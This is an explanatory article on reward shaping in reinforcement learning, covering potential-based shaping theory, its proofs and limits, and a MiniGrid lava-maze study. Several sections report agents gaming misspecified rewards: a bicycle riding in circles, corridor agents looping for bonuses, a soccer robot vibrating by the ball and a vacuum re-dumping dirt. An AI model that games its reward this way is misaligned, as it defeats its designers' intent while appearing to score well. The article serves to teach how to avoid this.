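# Reward shaping and the domain knowledge hidden in reinforcement-learning objectives

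## Rewards, policies and what shaping adds

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a number called a reward after each action, and adjusts its behaviour to collect a larger total reward over time. Reward shaping adds further rewards to the ones that mark success, so that the agent learns faster or behaves in a particular way. The designer, the person or team that sets up the training, chooses these extra rewards based on beliefs about how to do the task. If those beliefs are wrong, or the designer picks poor numbers, the agent can end up pursuing something other than the task.

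### A corridor with a goal at one end

In a simple example, an agent moves along a corridor of eleven cells, numbered 0 to 10. It starts in cell 0, at the left end, and the goal is cell 10. At each step it moves one cell left or right, except that a move left from cell 0 leaves it where it is. The agent receives a reward of 1 for entering the goal, which ends the episode (one complete attempt), and 0 for every other step.

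These rules define a Markov decision process (MDP), the usual formal model of a reinforcement-learning task. An MDP has a set of states (the cells), a set of actions (left and right), transition probabilities (the probability of each next state after each action; here every move succeeds), a reward function that sets the reward for each step, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the current state contains everything about the past that affects the future. The cell number meets this condition because the agent's route to cell 6 does not affect what happens when it next moves right.

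A policy is a rule that says which action to take in each state, or with what probability to take each one. "Always go right" is a policy, and so is tossing a coin. To compare policies one needs the return, which is the sum of the rewards in an episode with later rewards weighted by powers of γ:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, an agent that walks straight to the goal gets its single reward on the tenth step, for a return of 0.9⁹, or about 0.39. An agent that arrives on the thirtieth step gets about 0.05. Without discounting, both would get 1. An exercise in Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), the field's standard textbook, describes a designer who gives a maze robot a reward of 1 for escaping and 0 otherwise, with no discounting. The robot never gets any better at escaping, because every escape earns the same return however long it takes.

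The value function gives the expected return from each state under a given policy. Under the best policy, whose value function is written V*, cell 9 is worth 1, cell 8 is worth 0.9, cell 7 is worth 0.81, and so on down to 0.39 at the start. An agent that had these numbers could act perfectly by stepping to the neighbouring cell with the higher value. The agent does not start with them, and most reinforcement-learning algorithms consist largely of ways to estimate them from experience.

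### Why a sparse reward is hard to learn from

The corridor's reward is sparse, meaning that it arrives rarely and typically only at success. A dense reward arrives at many or all steps. Sparse rewards are easy to write but hard to learn from, for two reasons.

The first is that an agent with no experience acts more or less at random, and random actions seldom reach a distant goal. In the corridor, a coin-tossing agent needs 2 steps on average to get from cell 0 to cell 1, then 4 more to reach cell 2 for the first time, then 6 more to reach cell 3, because it keeps drifting back. For a goal N cells away, the total is N(N + 1). That makes 110 steps for the corridor of eleven cells, 10,100 for a goal 100 cells away and about a million for a goal 1,000 cells away. If the designer cuts episodes off after 1,000 steps, an agent 100 cells from the goal will reach it in about three episodes per thousand.

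This task is still fairly easy, because a wrong move sets the agent back only one cell. If every wrong move sent the agent back to the start, as a fall does in a balancing task, the average would be 2ᴺ⁺¹ − 2 steps, which is 2,046 for ten cells, about two million for twenty and about two billion for thirty.

The second difficulty is credit assignment, a term that dates to the computer scientist Marvin Minsky in 1961. By the time the coin-tossing agent reaches the goal, it has made about 110 moves, of which on average 55 went right and 55 went left or into the wall. The single reward at the end does not show which were which. A simple algorithm that updates each cell's value from that of the next cell visited will change only its estimate for cell 9 after this first success. The estimates for earlier cells will change only in later episodes. Some better algorithms keep eligibility traces, which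 are fading records of recently visited states, so that one reward can update many estimates at once.

These remedies do not always work. Sutton and Barto describe a simulation in which Reddy and colleagues trained a glider to climb in rising columns of air. Each episode lasted two and a half minutes, with a decision every second. The researchers first rewarded the agent at the end of each episode for the altitude it had gained, with a large penalty for touching the ground. The agent failed to learn, even with eligibility traces. After trying several alternatives, the researchers settled on a reward that combined the vertical speed and vertical acceleration of the wind at every step, and the agent then learned in a few hundred episodes. But writing that reward required knowing which properties of the air matter to a glider, which is much of what the agent might otherwise have discovered.

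### From pigeons to robots

Animal trainers faced the same problem earlier. The psychologist B. F. Skinner and colleagues wanted a pigeon to bowl by swiping a wooden ball with its beak, and they waited a long time for a swipe they could reward. They then decided to reward anything remotely like a swipe, perhaps at first just looking at the ball, and to become more selective as the bird improved. Within minutes the pigeon was knocking the ball around the box. Skinner called the technique shaping, a word that *Training Petting Zoo Sheep to Act Like Petting Zoo Sheep* traces to his article "How to Teach Animals". The idea took hold in robot learning in the early 1990s. Vijaykumar Gullapalli and Andrew Barto proposed shaping in 1992 as a way to accelerate reinforcement learning, and *Leveraging human knowledge in tabular reinforcement learning* (2018) credits reward shaping to Maja Matarić's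 1994 work on robots. Skinner kept raising the standard for a reward, whereas much of the later work adds a fixed term to the reward. Sutton and Barto use the word in the older sense, for a reward that changes in stages until it matches the original problem.

The usual modern formula is r′ = r + F, as in, for example, *Learning to Utilize Shaping Rewards* (2020). Here r is the task reward, F is the shaping reward, and r′ is the sum the agent receives. In the corridor, F might give 0.1 for each step to the right. Both difficulties then disappear, because the agent's first move to the right is rewarded immediately and each later move is rewarded or not on its own.

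Shaping can also change which policy is best. With a bonus of 0.1, walking to the goal is still the best the agent can do. With a bonus of 0.3, an agent in cell 9 gets 1.3 for entering the goal, which ends the episode. If it instead steps back to cell 8, forward to cell 9, and so on forever, its return is about 1.42, so the best policy never enters the goal. *Mapping Instructions and Visual Observations to Actions with Reinforcement Learning* (2017) gives the extreme case in which F = −r, so the sum is always zero and all policies are equally good. According to *Learning to Utilize Shaping Rewards*, early work on shaping ignored this danger, and potential-based shaping, which derives F from a score for each state, was the first method to guarantee against it.

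### A guide to the task, or part of the task

Designers use shaping for two purposes, and the word does not distinguish them.

One purpose of shaping is to guide the agent through a task that the task reward already defines. This guidance is temporary in principle, even if nobody removes it. The survey *Reinforcement learning with human advice* (2020) describes a version with explicit removal, in which the agent receives a reward modelled on human feedback alongside the task reward, and the weight on the human-feedback reward decays during training.

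The other purpose is to specify behaviour that the designer wants but the task reward leaves out. Sutton and Barto suggest giving a robot arm a reward of 1 for every object it picks up and places, with a small penalty at each step for jerky motion. The penalty is there because the designer also wants smooth motion, not because it helps the arm place objects. If the penalty is removed, the arm may well stop moving smoothly.

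*A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Wu and Lin, 2018) offers a purer example. A simulated robot crosses a room of ten by ten squares to fetch milk. The room contains sixteen babies, five of them crying. The task reward is 20 for reaching the milk and −1 for any other step, so 48,620 shortest routes are equally good under it, and only the shaping reward takes the babies' welfare into account. The shaping reward compares the robot's policy with one drawn from human behaviour. It penalises the robot for favouring actions that people almost never take, such as moving onto a quiet baby, and rewards it for actions that people nearly always take but it tends to neglect, such as comforting a crying one. The trained robot comforted more babies than the humans in the data did.

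Yet Wu and Lin's background section introduces reward shaping as an efficient way to speed up learning. Papers often shift between these two purposes. *Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, which studies a simulated two-legged walker, presents shaping as a way both to build in prior beliefs about the final policy and to encourage or discourage behaviours. A designer who rewards a walker for keeping its torso upright may never have decided whether the reward is a hint about how to walk or a demand about how walking should look.

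Whether a shaping reward guides learning or specifies a wanted behaviour affects how a designer's mistake is detected. A bad guide lowers the task reward, which anyone can measure. But if the designer misstates a wanted behaviour, the agent may score perfectly on every specified reward, and only a person who looks at the behaviour and dislikes it will notice the mistake.

### Domain knowledge, autonomy and reward hacking

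Domain knowledge is what the designer knows about a task that the agent would otherwise have to learn from experience. The bonus for steps to the right contains one such fact, that the goal lies to the right, and in a corridor that fact is the entire solution. Even an agent with γ = 0, which considers only the next reward, would walk straight to the goal without having learned that it exists. Marco Dorigo and Marco Colombetti also set γ to zero in their 1994 robot work, according to the survey of human advice, and so treated the trainer's feedback as a judgment of each action by itself.

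Designers also build in domain knowledge when they choose what the agent can observe, which actions it has, where it starts and what data it sees. The "human behaviour" in Wu and Lin's experiment came from a random walk that obeyed two rules about babies with probability 0.95, so the researchers' own ethical rules entered the shaping reward through synthetic data. Sutton and Barto prefer to keep knowledge about how to reach the goal out of the reward. They warn that a chess program rewarded for taking pieces might learn to take pieces and lose the game. They recommend putting such knowledge into the agent's initial policy or initial value estimates, where later experience can correct it.

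The standard definition of autonomy comes from Russell and Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence*. An agent lacks autonomy to the extent that it "relies on the prior knowledge of its designer" rather than on its own percepts (what its sensors deliver) and learning processes. *Agents Situated in Environments* gives the everyday engineering sense, which is acting without human intervention. A machine can run for years without an operator and still have little autonomy in Russell and Norvig's sense. Their example is the dung beetle, which plugs its nest with a ball of dung. If someone takes the ball away on the journey, the beetle still goes through the motions of plugging the nest. Russell and Norvig do not ask for complete autonomy from the start, since an agent with neither experience nor help could only act at random, and the corridor example shows the drawback of doing so.

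Shaping makes the definition awkward to apply, because a shaping reward is part of the agent's experience during training but contains the designer's answer. It seems more accurate to count knowledge that arrives through the reward as the designer's than as something the agent learned for itself, as a change in the world shows. If the goal moves to the left end of the corridor and the agent starts at the right end, but steps to the right still earn a bonus of 0.1, walking to the goal has a return of 0.39, while stepping back and forth beside the right-hand wall has a return of 0.47. An agent that learns this task perfectly will stay by the wall, much like the beetle with its missing ball. Not all shaping reduces autonomy, however. In Konidaris and Barto's *Autonomous Shaping* (2005), an agent learned its own shaping rewards from a series of easier tasks, so the knowledge in them came from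 the agent's past rather than from a person's.

Reward hacking means earning high reward in a way that defeats the designer's purpose. Russell and Norvig imagine a vacuum cleaner that is rewarded for the amount of dirt it picks up, so it tips the dirt back onto the floor to clean it again. The agent that shuttles between cells 8 and 9 for a bonus of 0.3 does something similar. Each follows the best policy for the reward it receives, so neither has made an error. Calling the behaviour hacking requires knowing what the designer wanted, which may not be clear from the reward alone.

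For any shaped reward, we can ask what the designer knew about the task, where that knowledge entered, what the agent learned, and what it still had to discover. In the corridor with a bonus of 0.1, the designer knew where the goal was and wrote this into the reward. The agent learned to walk right and had almost nothing left to discover.

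## The bicycle that rode in circles and the theorem that followed

The best-known failure of reward shaping involved a simulated bicycle. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) first had an agent learn to keep the bicycle upright. They then set a combined task of staying upright and riding to a particular place. They warned that this is less straightforward than it may seem, because the agent has to learn both skills at once. An agent that cannot yet balance falls over long before it nears the goal, so it would almost never receive a reward for arriving.

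Their agent learned with an algorithm called Sarsa(λ), named after the sequence state, action, reward, state, action. For every pair of a state s and an action a, Sarsa keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return the agent can expect if it takes a in s and then follows its current policy. After each step, the algorithm moves this estimate a little towards the reward just received plus γ times the estimate for the next pair. The λ sets how quickly the eligibility traces fade.

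To help the agent find the goal, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded it for driving towards the goal but did not penalise it for driving away. The agent drove in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. In the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) quotes their explanation that this behaviour was "actually rewarded by the reinforcement function".

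Suppose the goal is far away and the reward is proportional to the distance gained toward it. On a circle of that size, the bicycle gains 40 to 100 metres on half of each lap and loses the same distance on the other half. If the designers reward the gain but don't penalize the loss, each lap earns the same reward as 40 to 100 metres of real progress, and the agent can ride any number of laps.

The designers were right about the direction of the goal, but they rewarded the agent for moving toward it without penalizing it for moving away. The agent had learned from experience to stay on the bicycle. Randløv and Alstrøm went on to solve the combined task, and the flaw they identified suggests a general fix, which is to take back the reward the agent received for progress whenever it undoes that progress.

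*Shaping* (Parr, 2024) describes a similar problem with a robot soccer player that is rewarded for scoring and given an extra reward for getting the ball. The extra rewards can add up to more than the goals are worth, and the robot then vibrates beside the ball, touching it repeatedly without trying to score.

### The same mistake in a short corridor

In an example adapted from Klassen's slides, an agent starts in cell 0 of a corridor, three steps from the goal in cell 3. Every step has a reward of −1, and the step into the goal adds 100. The designer adds a bonus of 3 for each forward step and, like Randløv and Alstrøm, no penalty for a backward one. A forward step now has a reward of 2 and a backward step −1, so the agent gains 1 each time it steps forward and back.

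Whether looping beats going to the goal depends on γ. At γ = 0.99, looping for ever between cells 0 and 1 is worth (2 − 0.99)/(1 − 0.99²), or about 51, while the direct route is worth 2 + 0.99 × 2 + 0.99² × 102, or about 104. At γ = 0.999, looping is worth about 501 and the direct route about 106. Looping becomes the better choice when γ rises above roughly 0.995. A designer might test the reward at γ = 0.99, see the agent reach the goal, and later raise γ to 0.999 to give distant rewards more weight. With the same reward, the agent would then learn to loop instead of going to the goal.

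Subtracting 3 for each backward step removes the gain. A forward step still gives +2, but a backward step now gives −4, so a loop totals −2, the same as two steps in the original task. The table compares the two policies under four rewards, rounded to whole numbers. The last row uses a potential, which the next part explains.

| Reward | Direct, γ = 0.99 | Looping, γ = 0.99 | Direct, γ = 0.999 | Looping, γ = 0.999 |
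|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 95 | −100 | 97 | −1,000 |
| Plus 3 for each forward step | 104 | 51 | 106 | 501 |
| Plus 3 forward, minus 3 backward | 104 | −98 | 106 | −998 |
| Plus a potential-based reward | 95 | −100 | 97 | −1,000 |

### Paying for a change of position

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this repair into a general rule and traced several well-known shaping "bugs" to rewards that break it. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which expresses how promising the state is. The shaping reward for moving from s to s′ is then

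F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

In the corridor, the designer could set Φ to 0, 3 and 6 in cells 0, 1 and 2, and to 0 in the goal. At γ = 0.99, moving from cell 0 to cell 1 earns 0.99 × 3 − 0 = 2.97, and moving back earns 0.99 × 0 − 3 = −3. The move back comes one step later, so discounting reduces its −3 to −2.97 in the return, and the two cancel exactly. The flat bonus and charge of 3 leave 0.03 in each loop, which is why the third row of the table shows −98 for looping rather than −100.

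The theorem of Ng and colleagues has two parts, sufficiency and necessity. If F has the potential form, a policy is optimal with the shaping reward exactly when it is optimal without it, whatever the task's transition probabilities and task reward. If F does not have this form, adding it changes the best policy for some choice of transition probabilities and task reward. When γ = 1, the theorem also requires that every policy eventually reaches a final state, after which no more rewards come, because the returns might otherwise be infinite.

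According to *Reward Shaping* (2025), a set of lecture notes, Porteus had already established in 1975 a result similar to the sufficiency half of the theorem, under the name "transformation method".

### Why a potential cannot change the best policy

One proof starts from the Bellman equation, which ties the value of an action to the values of the actions that can follow it. Let Q*(s, a) be the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. Then

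Q*(s, a) = E[ r + γ max Q*(s′, a′) ],

where E averages over the possible next states s′, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. Now subtract Φ(s) from both sides. Inside the brackets, add γΦ(s′) and take it away again:

Q*(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[ r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max (Q*(s′, a′) − Φ(s′)) ].

The terms r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) are the task reward plus the shaping reward, which is what the agent receives, so Q* − Φ satisfies the Bellman equation of the shaped task. That equation has only one solution when γ is below 1, so Q*(s, a) − Φ(s) is the optimal value of action a in the shaped task. Shaping lowers the value of every action in state s by the same amount, Φ(s), and therefore doesn't change which action is best.

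The other proof adds up the shaping rewards along a route s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The agent gains γΦ(s₁) when it arrives in s₁ and loses the same amount when it leaves, and the same happens in every later state. These terms cancel, forming what is called a telescoping sum, and after T steps only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) is left. If the potentials are bounded and γ is below 1, the first term approaches zero as T grows, so the total approaches −Φ(s₀). The agent cannot influence its starting state, so this total is the same for every policy and shaping cannot favour one over another.

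Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, compare this with potential energy in physics, where the energy needed to get from one point to another depends only on the two points, not the path. A walker who returns to the foot of a hill has gained no height, however many loops they walked.

Bahrpeyma (2026) points out in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that single steps of a loop can earn positive shaping reward. The agent still cannot raise its total by looping.

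The γ in the formula matters too, although Parr notes that people sometimes leave it out. Without it, F is Φ(s′) − Φ(s), and the terms no longer cancel. An endless route earns −Φ(s₀) plus (1 − γ) times the discounted sum of the potentials of all the states visited later. In effect, the agent receives a small bonus for staying in states with high potential. At γ = 0.99, the bonus is a hundredth of the potential per step. That may be too little to matter, but it can lead the agent to linger if the potentials are large and the task reward is small.

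### Good policies stay good

Trained agents seldom reach the optimum, so a guarantee about optimal policies alone would be of limited use. With only that guarantee, an agent could come close to the best shaped return and still do badly at the task. Potential-based shaping rules this out. Klassen notes that the identity behind the Bellman proof holds for any policy, so shaping lowers every policy's value at state s by Φ(s).

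The gap in return between any policy and the best one is therefore the same with and without shaping. In the corridor at γ = 0.99, looping returns about 195 less than the direct route in both the first and the last row of the table. Under the flat forward bonus the gap is only about 53, and at γ = 0.999 looping returns more than the direct route.

### What the necessity half assumes

The necessity half of the theorem is easy to overstate. Its proof can be sketched with a result from Jenner and colleagues, who show that if, from any given state, every endless route has the same total shaping reward, then F must come from some potential. So an F that does not come from a potential must give different totals for two routes out of the same state. Suppose it gives 3 more for route A than for route B, in a task where the agent has to choose between them and the task reward is 2 higher on B. The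 agent should take B without shaping, but with shaping it does better by 1 on A.

This argument depends on being free to invent such a task. Ng and colleagues assumed that the designer knows nothing about the transition probabilities, so any state might follow any other after any action. Under that assumption, only potential-based shaping is safe for every task the designer cannot rule out. Another form of shaping reward may still be harmless in a particular task, as the bonus of 3 was at γ = 0.99.

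Designers usually know something about how their task works, such as that an agent in a grid cannot jump from one corner to the opposite one. Jenner and colleagues proved that this partial knowledge often does not make other shaping rewards safe. Instead of assuming complete ignorance, they assumed only that wherever two different states might follow the present one, the designer cannot rule out that the agent controls which comes next. Under this assumption, only potential-based shaping is sure to be safe. The assumption still holds for a designer who knows that the task is a grid but not where the walls are or how reliably the moves work.

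A designer who knows all the transition probabilities can choose from a wider range of shaping rewards. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, observes that a shaping reward is harmless if, in each state, its expected value is the same for every action. The designer can check this only by knowing where each action leads. Other methods use the structure of an episode. Bahrpeyma describes a 2024 method, Generalized Reward Matching, which can start from a bonus that is not potential-based, provided that later corrections subtract all of it before the episode ends.

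### Endings, time limits and moving potentials

If a route stops after T steps, as most do in training, the telescoping sum leaves behind the term γᵀΦ(s_T). Grześ gives an example in which this term breaks the guarantee. An agent in a state with potential 0 can end the episode in either of two states. The first gives a task reward of 100 and has a potential of 10, while the second gives no task reward and has a potential of 1,000. With shaping, the first ending is worth 100 + 10γ and the second 1,000γ, so the agent prefers the second whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1. At γ = 0.99, the values are about 110 and 990.

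In 2010 Grześ had proposed to fix this by giving no shaping reward on the last step. That does not work, because the designer could have put the same lopsided potentials on the states just before the endings. The 2017 paper instead sets the potential of every final state to zero, so the agent loses on the last step whatever potential it has built up. In the corridor, the step from cell 2 into the goal carries a shaping reward of 0 − 6 = −6. This penalty offsets the bonuses the agent collected on the way, though it may look like a punishment for succeeding.

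The third row of the table shows a mild case of the same problem. A flat bonus of 3 on the last step gives the goal a potential of about 9 and overvalues the direct route by about 9. This does not change the best policy in a corridor with one goal, but it might if there were two goals with unequal potentials.

A time limit creates final states that the designer may not think of as final. If the training program stops each episode after 1,000 steps, whatever state the agent has reached is the last one, and its potential remains in the total shaping reward. A designer who has set Φ to zero at the goal could still be rewarding the agent for being in a high-potential state when time runs out. Grześ's rule is to treat the potential as zero wherever an episode stops. The same state can keep its usual potential in episodes that pass through it.

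Leftover potential can also change which outcomes are stable in games between several agents. Grześ used a game in which two agents choose their moves together and can end up with a reward of 10, 9 or −10. Normally they would not settle on −10, because one of them could do better by changing its move. When Grześ stopped the game after two steps and gave the −10 state a large potential, heading there became a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither agent could gain by changing its policy alone.

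Potentials that change during training are another hazard. A designer may want to revise Φ as the agent learns, or to compute it from the agent's own estimates. Devlin and Kudenko proved in 2012 that this is safe if the shaping reward uses the potential in force at each moment:

F = γΦ_{t+1}(s′) − Φ_t(s).

When the agent arrives in s′, it receives the potential s′ has at that moment, and it gives back the same amount when it leaves. The terms therefore still cancel, and the total shaping reward is still the negative of the starting potential. As before, the potentials must be bounded, or the potential of the final state must be fixed in advance, normally at zero.

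Modern training software can break this condition unnoticed. Many algorithms store past steps and learn from them again later. Bahrpeyma warns about programs that update the arrival potential of a stored step but leave its departure potential at the old value. The step's potentials then no longer match those of the neighbouring steps, and the guarantee fails. Recomputing both from the current potential gives ordinary potential-based shaping, although the agent then learns from a series of slightly different rewards. The guarantee also becomes weaker if Φ depends on the agent's value estimates, because it then applies to a larger process that includes those estimates and not directly to the original task.

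### An attempt to use any advice at all

Advice about actions is hard to express as a potential. A coach can say "go right or down" without knowing how promising each square of a grid is. If the coach gives the same potential to a recommended action in two neighbouring states, moving between those states may earn a shaping reward of zero, so the advice is lost.

In 2015 Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues, in *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, proposed a way round this. The coach writes an ordinary reward, say 1 for each recommended action. While the agent learns the task, it also learns a second table of values, Φ(s, a), in which the coach's reward counts with its sign reversed. If A(s, a) is the advice reward, these values settle where

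Φ(s, a) = −A(s, a) + γE[Φ(s′, a′)].

Rearranging this shows that γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) equals A(s, a) on average. So the agent should receive the coach's advice as a potential difference and keep the guarantee.

Harutyunyan and colleagues tested the method on a simplified version of the bicycle problem, a 20-by-20 grid with the goal in the corner opposite the start. The advice rewarded every move right or down. When they added this reward directly, the agent got worse over 100 episodes as it learned to collect the advice reward without reaching the goal. With the same advice passed through the learned potential, the agent learned faster than one with no advice.

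In *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), including Harutyunyan, identified a mistake in the 2015 proof. The proof summed the shaping rewards from the start of training, which gives a shift in the agent's values of Φ₀(s, a), the initial potential. This shift disappears if all initial potentials are zero, but the result holds only for the first state and action. At time t the shift is Φ_t(s, a), the potential at that time, which is no longer zero. This would not matter for Devlin and Kudenko's potentials, which depend only on the state and so shift the values of all actions in it equally. The 2015 potential also depends on the action, so the shift can change which action looks best.

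There is also a simpler reason to doubt that the method could have worked. Once Φ has settled, each action earns the coach's reward on average, so the agent has the same incentives as if the designer had added that reward directly. Adding a reward directly can teach the wrong behavior, as it did when Randløv and Alstrøm's bicycle learned to ride in circles.

The 2015 experiments could not have revealed the flaw, because the advice in them was good. Behboudian and colleagues used a two-by-two grid and advice that rewarded moves away from the goal. The agent never settled on the best policy, even when they made it explore more. They then corrected the method by adding Φ_t back whenever the agent chose an action. The corrected agent found the best policy despite the bad advice, but with good advice it learned more slowly than an agent with no advice. They attribute this to the potentials becoming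 more negative as training goes on, so that the correction subtracts more for a recommended action than the shaping reward had earlier added for it.

Behboudian and colleagues' own alternative, policy invariant explicit shaping, leaves the reward unchanged. The agent learns the values of the task and the values of the advice separately, and chooses actions by a weighted sum of the two. The weight on the advice falls to zero over a set number of episodes, after which the agent uses only the task values. This worked with both good and bad advice in the small grid, and it sped up learning with good advice in the larger grid and in a pole-balancing task. But the researchers chose the rate of decay to suit the quality of the advice. In the small grid, the weight reached zero after about 5 episodes for bad advice and 50 for good advice. Someone who does not know whether the advice is good cannot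 tune the decay this way.

### Shaping as a first guess

Wiewiora found what may be the clearest account of what potential-based shaping does. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, compared two agents that learn by Q-learning, a close relative of Sarsa. After each step, Q-learning changes its estimate for the action taken by

α[ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ],

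where the learning rate α sets the size of the change. One agent receives the shaping reward and starts with some table of values. The other receives only the task reward, but its table starts higher by Φ(s) in every state s.

Suppose both agents have the same experiences, and suppose that up to some point their tables have changed by the same amounts. The second agent's values are then still higher by Φ(s). On the next step, the bracket for the first agent is

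r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a).

For the second agent, substituting Q(s′, a′) + Φ(s′) for Q(s′, a′) and Q(s, a) + Φ(s) for Q(s, a) in the ordinary formula gives the same expression. So both tables change by the same amount again, and since neither has changed at the start, their total changes stay equal throughout training.

The agents also behave alike. In a given state, their values differ by the same constant, Φ(s), for every action, and most methods of choosing an action depend only on the differences between action values. These methods include always taking the highest-valued action, doing so with an occasional random move, and the softmax rule, which makes higher-valued actions more likely. The result extends to Sarsa and to eligibility traces. For tasks with a manageable list of states, Wiewiora advises skipping the shaping reward and initializing the value table with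 the potential.

The equivalence is less certain for agents that use a neural network instead of a table, because an update for one state also changes the values of others. Wiewiora thought shaping might still be useful where states are continuous, and Bahrpeyma cautions against assuming that the equivalence carries over to nonlinear approximators such as neural networks.

The equivalence also means that a potential that makes the starting values too low can slow the agent badly, even though the best policy is unchanged. Earlier work had shown that starting values affect how long an agent takes to reach a goal for the first time. This time can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions if the values are too low, but it grows only polynomially if they are optimistic and the environment has no randomness. The choice of Φ therefore largely decides how much the agent gains from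 shaping.

Potential-based shaping therefore indirectly follows Sutton and Barto's advice to put domain knowledge into the initial values. The potential enters through the reward, but it works as a prior belief about which states are good, and experience can correct it.

For the same reason, a potential cannot add a new goal to the task. In Wu and Lin's simulated room, the task reward did not distinguish between the shortest routes to the milk. A potential that gave low scores to squares with babies on them would leave those routes equally good. The agent might avoid the babies early in training, but the reward would give it no lasting reason to. A designer who wants the babies left undisturbed has to change the task reward or add a shaping reward that the theorem does not cover.

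The long corridor with the goal moved to the left end shows the difference. There, the bonus for steps to the right kept the agent by the opposite wall. Suppose the designer replaces that bonus with a potential of 0.1 times the cell number, which also increases away from the goal. The agent again heads for the right wall at first. But it finds no task reward there, and its value estimates for the nearby cells fall until the cells further left look better. It eventually reaches the goal, though probably later than an agent with no guidance would.

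## A maze with lava: how the choice of potential decides what is learned

Under the theorem of Ng and colleagues, a designer can pick any potential without changing which policy is best. The theorem does not cover how long finding that policy will take, or what will happen to the agent on the way. Khabibullaev and Dandekar measured both in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (November 2026), which reports 160 training runs in two small mazes. They kept the learning algorithm and settings the same and changed only the shaping reward and the size of the agent's view.

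### Two mazes and four kinds of guidance

The mazes come from MiniGrid, a standard collection of small test worlds. The agent starts in the top left corner (column 1, row 1), and the goal is in the bottom right (column 7, row 7). A straight line of obstacles with a single opening lies between them. The line is a wall in SimpleCrossing and lava in LavaCrossing, where stepping into the lava ends the episode with no task reward. The program draws a new map for every episode, so the agent cannot memorise where the opening is. Reaching the goal earns a reward of 1 − 0.9 × (steps/324), and the program stops any episode after 324 steps.

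The agent can turn or step forward. It sees only a nearby 7×7 square of cells, or 5×5 in some runs, and has no memory. It learns with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which trains one neural network to choose actions and another, the critic, to estimate values. PPO also limits how far each update can change the policy.

Some agents received only the task reward. The others also received one of these:

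- A straight-line potential, Φ = −d/D, where d is the straight-line distance to the goal and D is that distance at the start.
- A shortest-path potential, Φ = −b/B, where b is the number of cells on the shortest route around walls and lava, and B is that number at the start.
- The straight-line potential with a lava warning, which lowers Φ by about 0.12 in cells next to lava.
- A bonus for every step that raises the straight-line potential, with no charge for steps that lower it. This repeats the mistake in Randløv and Alstrøm's bicycle reward, and it is not potential-based.

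The potentials are −1 at the start and 0 at the goal. They are also 0 in the lava, because the guarantee requires zero potential in every final state. Khabibullaev and Dandekar fixed the conditions, measures and statistical tests before training, and ran each combination ten times, for three million steps each time. Their main score is the success rate averaged over all of training, so an agent that learns early scores higher than one that learns late. The table gives the results for LavaCrossing. "Early deaths" is the share of episodes that ended in lava during the first 500,000 steps.

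| Guidance | Score, 7×7 view | Score, 5×5 view | Early deaths, 7×7 | Early deaths, 5×5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.56 | 0.44 | 23% | 19% |
| Straight-line potential | 0.45 | 0.45 | 53% | 58% |
| Straight-line with lava warning | 0.47 | not run | 56% | not run |
| Shortest-path potential | 0.84 | 0.79 | 29% | 43% |
| Non-potential bonus | 0.00 | not run | 8% | not run |

The shortest-path potential sped up learning with both views, although its advantage over no guidance was barely statistically significant with the larger view (p = 0.0499). The straight-line potential gave no clear gain and more than doubled early deaths.

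The unguided agents had trouble finding the opening. In five unguided runs with the larger view, the trained agents died in 2% of their final episodes but ran out of time in 22%. In 88% of the episodes that timed out, the agent had not crossed the lava line.

Only the shortest-path potential helps with this. Suppose the lava runs down column 4, with the opening in row 2, and the agent stands in column 3 of the bottom row. The goal is four cells away in a straight line, so the straight-line potential is −0.47, as if the agent were more than halfway there. But the route through the opening takes 14 steps, two more than from the start, so the shortest-path potential is −1.17. The shaping reward for the first step back up towards the opening is about 0.09 under the shortest-path potential and about −0.01 under the straight-line potential.

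In SimpleCrossing, shaping had little room to improve the score, because unguided agents already reached 0.89 with the larger view and 0.94 with the smaller one. With the smaller view, the straight-line potential lowered the score to 0.82 (p = 0.002), so it slowed learning even though it cannot change which policy is best.

None of the 20 runs with the non-potential bonus, ten in each maze, learned the task, and the agents went round in loops. Stepping back and forth between two neighbouring cells takes six actions, including the turns, and earns up to 0.12. Repeating this forever at γ = 0.99 is worth about 2.0, while a direct 20-step walk to the goal is worth less than 1.8, bonuses included. The bonus contains the same information about distance as the straight-line potential and differs only in that the agent keeps its reward when it retreats.

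### Why a step into lava earns more than a step towards the goal

Consider an agent next to the lava and halfway to the goal under the straight-line potential. D is about 8.5, so d is about 4.2 and Φ is −0.5. If the agent steps into the lava, it arrives in a final state with potential 0, and its shaping reward is

0.99 × 0 − (−0.5) = +0.5.

If it takes the best possible step towards the goal, the distance falls by 1 and the shaping reward is

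−0.99 × (d − 1)/D + d/D = (0.99 + 0.01d)/D, or about +0.12.

So the agent earns four times as much for dying as for making progress. Stepping into the lava is still never the best choice, because the shaping rewards that follow add up to the same discounted total whatever the agent does, and only an agent that reaches the goal also gets the task reward. From the halfway point, the shaping total is 0.5. An agent that steps into the lava receives it all at once, while an agent that walks to the goal receives it over several steps. An agent that stood still for ever would receive 0.005 per step, which also adds up to 0.5 after discounting.

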